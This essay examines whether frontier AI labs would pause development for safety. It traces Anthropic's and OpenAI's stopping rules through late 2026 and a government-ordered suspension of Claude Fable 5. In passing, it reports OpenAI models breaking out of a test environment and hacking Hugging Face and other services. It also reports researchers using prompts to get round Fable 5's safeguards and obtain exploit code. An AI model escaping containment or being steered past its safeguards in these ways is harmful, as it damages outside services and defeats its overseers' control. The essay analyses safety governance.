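# Would a frontier AI lab pause development for safety? The evidence to December 2026

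## What counts as a pause

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A pause is a decision by such a company to stop or postpone some stage of its AI development for safety reasons until stated conditions are met. Since 2023, labs have promised to pause in certain circumstances, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had held work back. It is harder to tell whether a lab would still pause if that meant losing a great deal of money or its place among the leading labs, and the promises are weak evidence that it would.

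In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks it possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He may well mean it. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation in the essay of why Anthropic would notice that safe development had become impossible, or why it would then stop. An honest promise can fail at either point. The company might never come to the belief, since the people weighing the evidence have a strong interest in concluding that they can continue. Or it might come to the belief but face pressure to continue from investors, staff and competition with a rival a few months behind. A lab with no intention of stopping could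 just as easily publish the same sentence, and outsiders can tell the two labs apart only at a late stage, when stopping would do a lab serious commercial harm.

Past pauses are better evidence than promises, provided one knows what stopped. In his essay, Amodei rejected pausing but also disclosed that Anthropic had "delayed" the start of a training run. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described this delay as a pause. These positions are consistent if Amodei was rejecting a halt to AI development as a whole, since Anthropic postponed only one stage of it.

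### The stages of development

Pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, is the first stage and usually the largest. Amodei has said that it can take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* (November 2024). If a lab stops pretraining, it does not produce its next model, though it can keep improving the models it has.

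In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it based on its scores. Human experts may score the attempts, or a program may check whether the model's code runs. Many tasks now involve writing and running code or using tools, so a capable model can do damage during training. Stopping RL leaves the model's skills roughly where they are.

Labs test models during and after training, first internally and then through outside assessors who look for safety problems. Testing carries risks too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But a lab that stops all testing stops learning whether it can safely continue. OpenAI kept running smaller-scale evaluations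 while it held back larger work.

Internal deployment means that a company's own staff and systems use a model, before or without a public release. Outsiders can easily overlook this stage, but it matters because models now help build their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave this as the main reason progress had sped up since the summer. A lab that withholds a model from all customers can still get most of that acceleration by using the model internally.

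The final stage, release, gives the public access through an app or an interface for programmers. A lab may be selling one model while testing the next and pretraining a third, so "the lab has paused" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the model and the stage.

### From the weakest pause to the strongest

1. A release hold keeps a finished model from the public while training and internal use may go on. Even an unreleased model can push capabilities forward. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, relayed a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a model called Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it back, and used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score that model's answers.

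2. A hold on internal deployment takes the model away from the lab's own staff as well. OpenAI did this with a model trained for long-running tasks, as it described in July in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had seen failures that the existing tests missed, and the company restored limited access after adding monitoring and new evaluations.

3. A stop of RL training halts the improvement of models that already exist. OpenAI's two-week stop in the summer of 2026, which it disclosed in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), belongs here.

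4. A postponed pretraining run delays the next generation of models and every later stage that depends on it. Anthropic moved such a run from November 2026 to January 2027.

5. A stop of all capability research would end, for its duration, any work aimed at making models more able. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. Neither the OpenAI stop nor the Anthropic delay came near this.

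The order reflects how much future capability each step holds back, though parts of it are debatable. Pausing pretraining ranks above pausing RL training because a new model can't be RL-trained, tested or released until pretraining is finished. But a lab that postpones pretraining by a few weeks and trains its current models harder in the meantime may give up less progress than one that halts RL training altogether. The order doesn't account for how long a pause lasts or how much it costs. A four-month hold on releasing a finished product could easily lose more sales than a six-week delay to a training run whose results customers would not have seen for most of a year.

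### Six things to find out

Besides its place on the scale, a pause has six features that decide how much it reveals about the company.

- What triggered it: an incident, a danger threshold (a capability level at which the lab's own policy demands stronger safeguards), or precaution?
- Did the lab choose it, or did someone order it?
- Does it end on a date or on a condition?
- What did it cost?
- Did rivals continue?
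- Who checked?

The trigger for a pause matters because it affects how freely the company chose to stop. OpenAI attributed its summer slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. A company can hardly carry on as before after a public break-in, so stopping then says less about how OpenAI would treat a danger that only its own staff could see. Amodei, by contrast, said that no incident lay behind Anthropic's delay. That looks more like willingness, but it also means that Anthropic could choose a time when a delay would do it little harm.

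A pause can end on a set date, whether or not anyone has fixed anything, or when specified work is done. In a pause of the second kind, OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The weakness of such a condition is that the company that sets it usually also decides when it has been met. A good test for both kinds of pause is the question Amodei asked when he looked back at the 2023 calls for a pause, which he thought made little sense at the time: what would you do with the extra time?

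The public record has the least information about what a lab loses by pausing. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison applies only if rivals keep working, because no lab loses its position when all of them stop together. A lab that would join a general halt might never make a unilateral pause, in which one company stops while the others continue.

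As for checking, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic's announcement, raised the awkward point that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date and nobody outside would see the run begin. The same complaint applies to most pauses inside a private research programme. Amodei's proposed remedy is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, and in September he described them as the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. (Pacing is the labs' word of 2026 for slowing capability gains on purpose without stopping them.)

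### Delays that are not pauses

Labs often miss their own release dates. Anthropic had planned to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, but by November Amodei would say only that it would come "at some point", The Decoder reported. The explanations given were commercial or technical. Bloomberg had reported a slipping timetable and disappointing results from large training runs across the industry. SemiAnalysis thought the model had turned out well, but that a big model costs more to run, so Anthropic had little reason to sell it once a smaller one had learned most of its skills. Neither account includes a safety reason or a condition for release. This was an ordinary product delay, although it would have looked the same as a release hold to a customer waiting for the model.

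A compute shortage is harder to rule out as the reason for a delay. A lab without enough chips for its next run will postpone it until it has more, whereas a pause would end when safeguards improved. The two can be hard to tell apart because safeguards also use chips. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A company that was already short of chips could therefore truthfully say that it was making room for safety work. It is easier to tell which kind of delay it is if the company gives its reason beforehand and later gives some account of how it used the chips the delay freed up.

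A lab may pause by its own free decision, at a government's request, or under a legal order, and 2026 had examples across that range. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June, OpenAI had limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers after the US government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The public record does not establish how free OpenAI was to refuse.

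### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had heavy safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Three days later both became unavailable to all users, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. To customers, it looked as if a safety-minded company had withdrawn its most powerful product.

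The US government required the suspension. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), which also quoted the 30 June letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement. The broadcaster DW also reported that the government had ordered the suspension.

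Anthropic and the government disagreed about nearly everything else. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior administration official blamed the company's response to the problem and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. Anthropic is an interested party and the official is anonymous, but we don't need to choose between their accounts here, because in both the government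 imposed the stop.

The government lifted the controls on conditions. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of misuse. DW reported that Lutnick's letter tied the lifting of the controls to commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Axios noted that it was still unclear which changes had addressed the department's concern about foreign nationals. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days.

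This episode ranks near the bottom of the scale. The order cut off customers and some staff from two finished models, but it did not cover training. Rivals kept selling their models, though OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 in the same month. Unusually, an outside body checked compliance, since the government both set the terms and decided when Anthropic had met them. The deciding factor is the answer to the second question on the list, which is that Anthropic acted under an order. It complied while arguing that the same standard, applied across the industry, would "essentially halt all new model deployments", though it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process. The episode is evidence that a state can take a frontier model off the market within hours. It is not evidence that Anthropic would do so unprompted, and if the official's version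 is right, it counts slightly against that.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 2023: An open letter calls for a pause on giant AI experiments; Anthropic first promises in writing to pause under certain conditions.
- February 2026: Anthropic rolls back that promise, as Axios reported.
- 12 to 30 June 2026: US export controls keep Claude Fable 5 from its users.
- 20 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that it paused internal access to a long-running model.
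- 7 August 2026: OpenAI says that it is slowing the development and release of Astra.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI discloses a two-week stop of RL training; its largest run restarts on 28 August.
- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to pace the frontier.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic's pretraining delay makes the news, in a report by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

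## Anthropic's written promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic made the most explicit promise to pause of any lab. The promise was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 19 September 2023 until 24 February 2026. Anthropic then rewrote the policy and kept only a narrower duty to delay, which depends on its position relative to rivals. It announced no pause under the old rule, so outsiders never saw it obey the rule when that required a major sacrifice. They can still trace how the wording changed as models came closer to the capabilities it covered.

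### How the 2023 rule worked

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, meaning devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes. It set up AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired each degree of capability with the safeguards a model needed against misuse and theft of its weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would need the ASL-3 safeguards, stricter than those of ASL-2.

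Anthropic was to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in scale between the model it was testing and the next threshold, so that it would see the danger coming. Once a model reached a threshold, the matching safeguards had to be ready, and if they weren't, Anthropic had to stop. As a condition:

> Stop if C ≥ T and S < R.

Here C is the model's capability, T the danger threshold, S the safeguards in place and R the standard the threshold requires. The condition doesn't mention what other companies are doing. But the policy separately warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones, as Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

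When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the UK government, is more explicit. It describes the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting unilaterally.

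The rule was incomplete for the most dangerous models. In 2023 Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 measures, and it promised to write them before it reached ASL-3. It added some detail about higher safeguards in March 2025. But in February 2026, nine months after it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic (2026) still described the levels from ASL-4 up as "largely undefined". R therefore had no settled value at those levels, and nobody outside the company could have said when S fell short of it.

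### Amendments before the rule could bite

Anthropic could avoid a stop by building better safeguards, or by changing how it measured C, where it set T, or what it accepted as R. It amended all three between 2023 and 2026, though not every change made them looser.

In October 2024 Anthropic changed the policy's thresholds and tests. Autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, had been a trigger for stricter safeguards. It became a checkpoint for further testing, because Anthropic no longer thought such abilities required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, and it replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. This puts the burden of proof on the company but also leaves more to its judgement.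 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) both still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

In the same month Anthropic published a list of its own lapses, which remains in its public log of changes (Anthropic 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. None of these lapses was dangerous, and few companies would have volunteered them. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval between tests to six months, on the plausible ground that rushed testing was poor testing.

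The May 2025 amendment is harder to accept. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, just before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and it changed a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees acting for a foreign government. The new text excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It said that a prompt that got round the safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk.

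Karnofsky described the same problem from inside the company. He helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote that some colleagues thought the standard required protecting the weights even from technical staff with authorised access, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower bar, which he thinks the company probably met. On the stricter reading, S was below R and the rule called for a delay. Anthropic settled the question by writing the lower bar into the policy. The company may have been right about the risk, but a company that can lower the bar in its own policy can comply with it without ever pausing.

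By early 2026 the tests were also becoming inadequate. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was increasingly hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the policy.

### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old ambition to keep risk low in absolute terms now sits among the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. What remains of the pause promise is in an appendix about competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its main clause applies when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor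 will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment as needed to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the same form as before:

> Stop if H and L, and not A.

H stands for the highly capable model, L for the lead and A for the strong argument. Each term is narrower than it looks.

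"Highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, in force from 8 July, gives two ways to cross it. The company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or two years' worth of AI progress could arrive in one, plausibly because of automation. In July Anthropic also ruled that the threshold is not met when AI tools speed research up dramatically but other factors keep the overall pace level. Its reason was that a level pace suggests no runaway acceleration, but the ruling means that AI could be doing a great deal of a lab's research before H applied.

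L must be based on clear evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these scenarios applies, and will then use its judgement. If it can't tell how close a rival is, the duty doesn't apply.

Another clause covers the opposite case, in which Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. If a single competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to copy it, but not necessarily to delay.

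In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix leaves out. It called this a clarification, since version 3.0 had never forbidden pausing. That is fair, but the sentence adds little, because any company is already free to pause.

Two documents take the place of the old rule. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets out goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic grades itself publicly on these goals, which are not hard commitments, and says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives an example. In February the company set a goal of being at least as good at finding ways round its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It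 set a target date of 1 January 2027, stated "moderate confidence", and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October Roadmap also includes plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development. If Anthropic misses a goal, it must report the failure but doesn't have to stop any work.

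The second, the Risk Report, appears every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must describe its models' abilities and its safeguards, estimate the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The report must also cover some internally deployed models. If the company judges the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because rivals would impose that risk anyway, it must say how it compares with them and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, must approve the report. Outside review is required when the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for a review.

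### One model under both rules

Suppose a lab has a model that can do the work of its whole research staff. The lab's security would stop ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, and the lab needs nine more months to fix that. Nobody can yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The original 2023 text had no threshold for AI research, so the fair comparison is with the 2023 rule as amended by 2025. Under that rule, the lab stops for nine months if its nearest rival is a year behind. If a careless rival is a week ahead, the rule still requires the lab to stop, but the lab can cite the warning in the policy and revise the policy to remove the commitment.

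Under version 3, the lab must delay if its nearest rival is clearly far behind. If the rival catches up after five months, the duty to delay lapses with four months of security work still to do, and the lab may proceed. If the rival was only five months behind at the outset, the lab might reasonably say that a competitor would "soon" have such a model, and the duty would never begin. The policy doesn't say how long "soon" is. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition that the rival be far behind may seldom hold for long.

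| Position of the lab | 2023 rule, as amended by 2025 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly in the lead | Stop until safeguards meet the standard | Delay until there is a strong argument for safety or the lead is gone |
| Level with rivals, at least one of them lax | Stop until safeguards meet the standard, unless the lab revises the rule because rivals keep no similar one | No duty to delay; explain the decision in a Risk Report |
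| Level with rivals, all of them demonstrably careful | Stop until safeguards meet the standard | Delay until precautions match theirs |

The middle row is the important one, because it takes only one careless competitor to put a lab there.

Version 3 also would not require a delay for a model that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research, even if Anthropic were two years ahead of every other lab. The two clauses that require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, and this one would not qualify. The old policy had a threshold for this capability and required matching safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 ones to more uses, which is less than it recommends for the industry as a whole.

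### The case for dropping the pledge

Karnofsky led the work on version 3 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He mainly argues that the old rule had begun to require something impossible. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and staff generally took those thresholds to require protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve the required security in time except by halting development, potentially for years, and he did not think Anthropic should do this alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors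 are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The thresholds also failed to provide the clear warning that Anthropic had hoped would persuade governments and other labs to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a lengthy laboratory trial failed to show that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone and thinks a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm. For the same reason, he leaned against keeping the old rule and openly invoking an exception clause, and he expected nobody to react if Anthropic did so. METR's 2023 proposal had included such a clause, under which a developer that continued anyway would tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

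His most telling argument is that the promise to pause made honest assessment harder. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced a ruinous pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, also lists this incentive among the company's reasons. A bad finding in a Risk Report doesn't automatically stop anything, so the report is easier to write candidly but does less to restrain the company.

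The defence supports the inference that the 2023 text overstated how likely Anthropic was to pause, and that deleting it changed that likelihood less than the headlines suggested. Karnofsky goes further and doesn't believe that any frontier lab will unilaterally pause or significantly slow down on the basis of this kind of policy. Anthropic's November 2026 delay isn't a counterexample, since Amodei presented it as voluntary rather than required by the RSP. The defence doesn't show that version 3 has removed the distortion. A lab in the lead still faces a costly delay if it declares a model highly capable, and it now has a second way to avoid that delay, which is to conclude that its lead isn't significant.

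The old rule still had value. Karnofsky credits it with protections against misuse that Anthropic would not otherwise have built, because everyone in the company knew that leadership had publicly committed to them. Anthropic says that the ASL-3 safeguards came at reasonable cost. So the rule led Anthropic to commit staff and money while compliance was affordable, but Anthropic removed it when it expected compliance to become very expensive.

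### The case against

Critics mostly accept that circumstances had changed, but they argue that a promise to stop is only useful if it survives such a change. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even under later pressure to abandon it, and that he should hold the company accountable. Another wrote that people had expected changes to the safeguards, not the removal of the if-then structure, and had made career decisions based on that expectation.

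Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom, and that his own writing on such commitments had discussed exception clauses all along. His record seems consistent. He also admits that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of a binding unilateral commitment. The company's answer to the UK government supports this, since it advertised the pause commitment alongside the word "unilaterally". Readers who believed the commitment was binding and unilateral had overlooked the policy's warning about other developers, but they were reading it as Anthropic had presented it.

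A commenter in the same discussion argued that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition it can rewrite whenever it likes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi similarly called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and said its central principle is trust. He still expected it to influence what Anthropic does.

The criticism is strongest on timing. Anthropic dropped the pledge two weeks after saying that it was struggling to rule out a threshold, when the most expensive thresholds were perhaps two years off. Karnofsky answers that retreating at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal, that companies scrap such commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. That is a good reason to retreat early, but if a company drops a rule early when it expects the rule to bind, and late when it doesn't, the rule never binds and outsiders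 learn the same thing in both cases.

The episode is strong evidence that a stopping rule Anthropic can amend will not by itself hold the company to a pause it thinks unwise. That is a reason to trust its next written promise less, including the lead condition. The episode is not evidence that Anthropic secretly broke the old rule, and it doesn't show that the company would refuse to pause if its leaders thought pausing right. On that question, its conduct is a better guide than its policy. When Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, listed version 3 among its failings in the autumn of 2026, Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, agreed that these choices had cost Anthropic a good deal but held that other considerations had forced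 several of them.

The discount should be larger because the new promise is as easy to change as the old one. Anthropic amended version 3 four times between April and July 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals, regulators and most of the public might not learn that Anthropic had dropped the lead condition until the day it stopped applying.

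## The stopping rules of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's duty to delay now depends on its lead over other labs, so what those labs have promised matters. OpenAI and Meta have written that they would halt development of a sufficiently dangerous model. Google DeepMind sets fairly easy conditions for further development. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set conditions for releasing a model but none for training one. The laws that apply to these companies mostly require them to publish a policy and follow it, rather than to stop development.

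All four companies were among the sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the pledge. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) discusses the commitments.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, separates commitments to stop deploying models from commitments to stop developing them. Under the first, a company stops deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge too early. Under the second, as described in the March 2025 edition, it halts development if such capabilities emerge before the appropriate mitigations. A lab that makes only the first commitment has not promised to stop development.

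### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first stopping rule in December 2023, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lower grades and defined the remaining two by what a model can do. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The harms it addresses are on the same scale as those in Anthropic's policy. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new one. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice make a known threat, while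 a Critical one could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat.

A High rating mainly affects release. Before deploying the model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must have suitable security controls during development. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the guidelines also call for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment. A High rating can therefore lead OpenAI to hold a model back from release or internal use, but training can continue as long as the security is good enough.

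At Critical, OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same instruction appears in all three areas. Read literally, OpenAI could end the halt by writing the standard down. But the framework separately requires that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so the fairer reading is that OpenAI must write the standard and also meet it:

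> Halt if K, and either R is unwritten or S < R.

In OpenAI's framework, K is a Critical capability, R is the Critical standard and S is the safeguards in place. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written R. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards for High models only, and the company said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Anthropic had left the same gap at its own higher levels. OpenAI's gap at least favours stopping, because the company must halt while the standard is missing.

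OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is very high. It requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. At four weeks a generation, OpenAI would have built three or more new generations before it could confirm that the pace had been sustained. OpenAI calls this pace a lagging indicator, so an early halt would depend on recognising the superhuman agent. Anthropic's comparable threshold is two years of progress in one year.

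### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

The 2025 version also contains an exception that lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in a risk area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

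This exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's duty applies by default and the company needs evidence about a rival to relax it, whereas Anthropic's duty begins only once it has clear evidence about its rivals. OpenAI could probably use the exception only after a rival had released a model, because it is hard to confirm what a competitor is doing with an unreleased one.

OpenAI could meet all of these conditions and still give up most of its protection. Suppose a rival's model refuses 20% of dangerous biology requests and OpenAI's standard is 95%. OpenAI might reason that anyone it turns away can go to the rival, so refusing only 30% would add little to the overall risk. It would still be more protective than the rival, and would meet every condition once it announced the change and supplied its evidence. The judgement about overall risk could prevent this, since a second lax model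 gives attackers another chance and some of them might not have access to the first, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

The clause also covers Critical systems, so it could shorten a halt to development. If OpenAI lowers R, it needs less S to resume work.

When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group considers whether safeguards are sufficient, it also weighs the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it has done so. OpenAI could therefore reach much the same result as under the exception clause without saying that it had made an exception.

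In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision brought "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. The claim has some basis because the new version requires a written report on the safeguards and how well they work. It is easier to defend when a company is acting alone than when a rival has already gone ahead.

### The unfinished rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was changing its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI described the change more mildly, writing that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It had expected to make the update before any model was rated Critical, but two weeks later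 it rated Astra its first Critical model under the existing version.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for RL training. They did not cover internal or external deployment, and the company said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It said it was building towards safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated next step. OpenAI published a further account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), on 18 November. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by the end of November, so the April 2025 version is still the one to judge OpenAI by.

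OpenAI has meanwhile adopted working rules that the old text lacks. Its August post describes one for individual training runs and tests. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is more precise than anything in the framework, but it applies only to the activity in question, so the teams can stop one run without the company slowing its research as a whole.

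The November post adds safety reviews. A model must pass one to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from there to customers. OpenAI assesses the model and its safeguards together and has said that it wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It gives no general pass mark, and writes only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations. Such reviews are an improvement because a lab could use them to hold back a model that no named threshold covers, but outsiders would struggle to show that the lab should have failed a model it passed.

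### Whether the framework guarantees anything

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory to examine what the April 2025 text makes a reader do. The theory studies the actions that an object invites or prevents. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked gate prevents entry. The researchers sorted the framework's provisions by verbs such as request, demand, encourage and allow, and compared its coverage with a catalogue of AI risks.

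Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests evaluation of a small minority of AI risks but requires it for none. The framework does not guarantee any particular time, resources or independence for the evaluations. They also found that it encourages deployment of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones unilaterally, especially if other developers do so. A board committee is supposed to hold the chief executive to account, but Coggins and colleagues consider that check fragile because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file".

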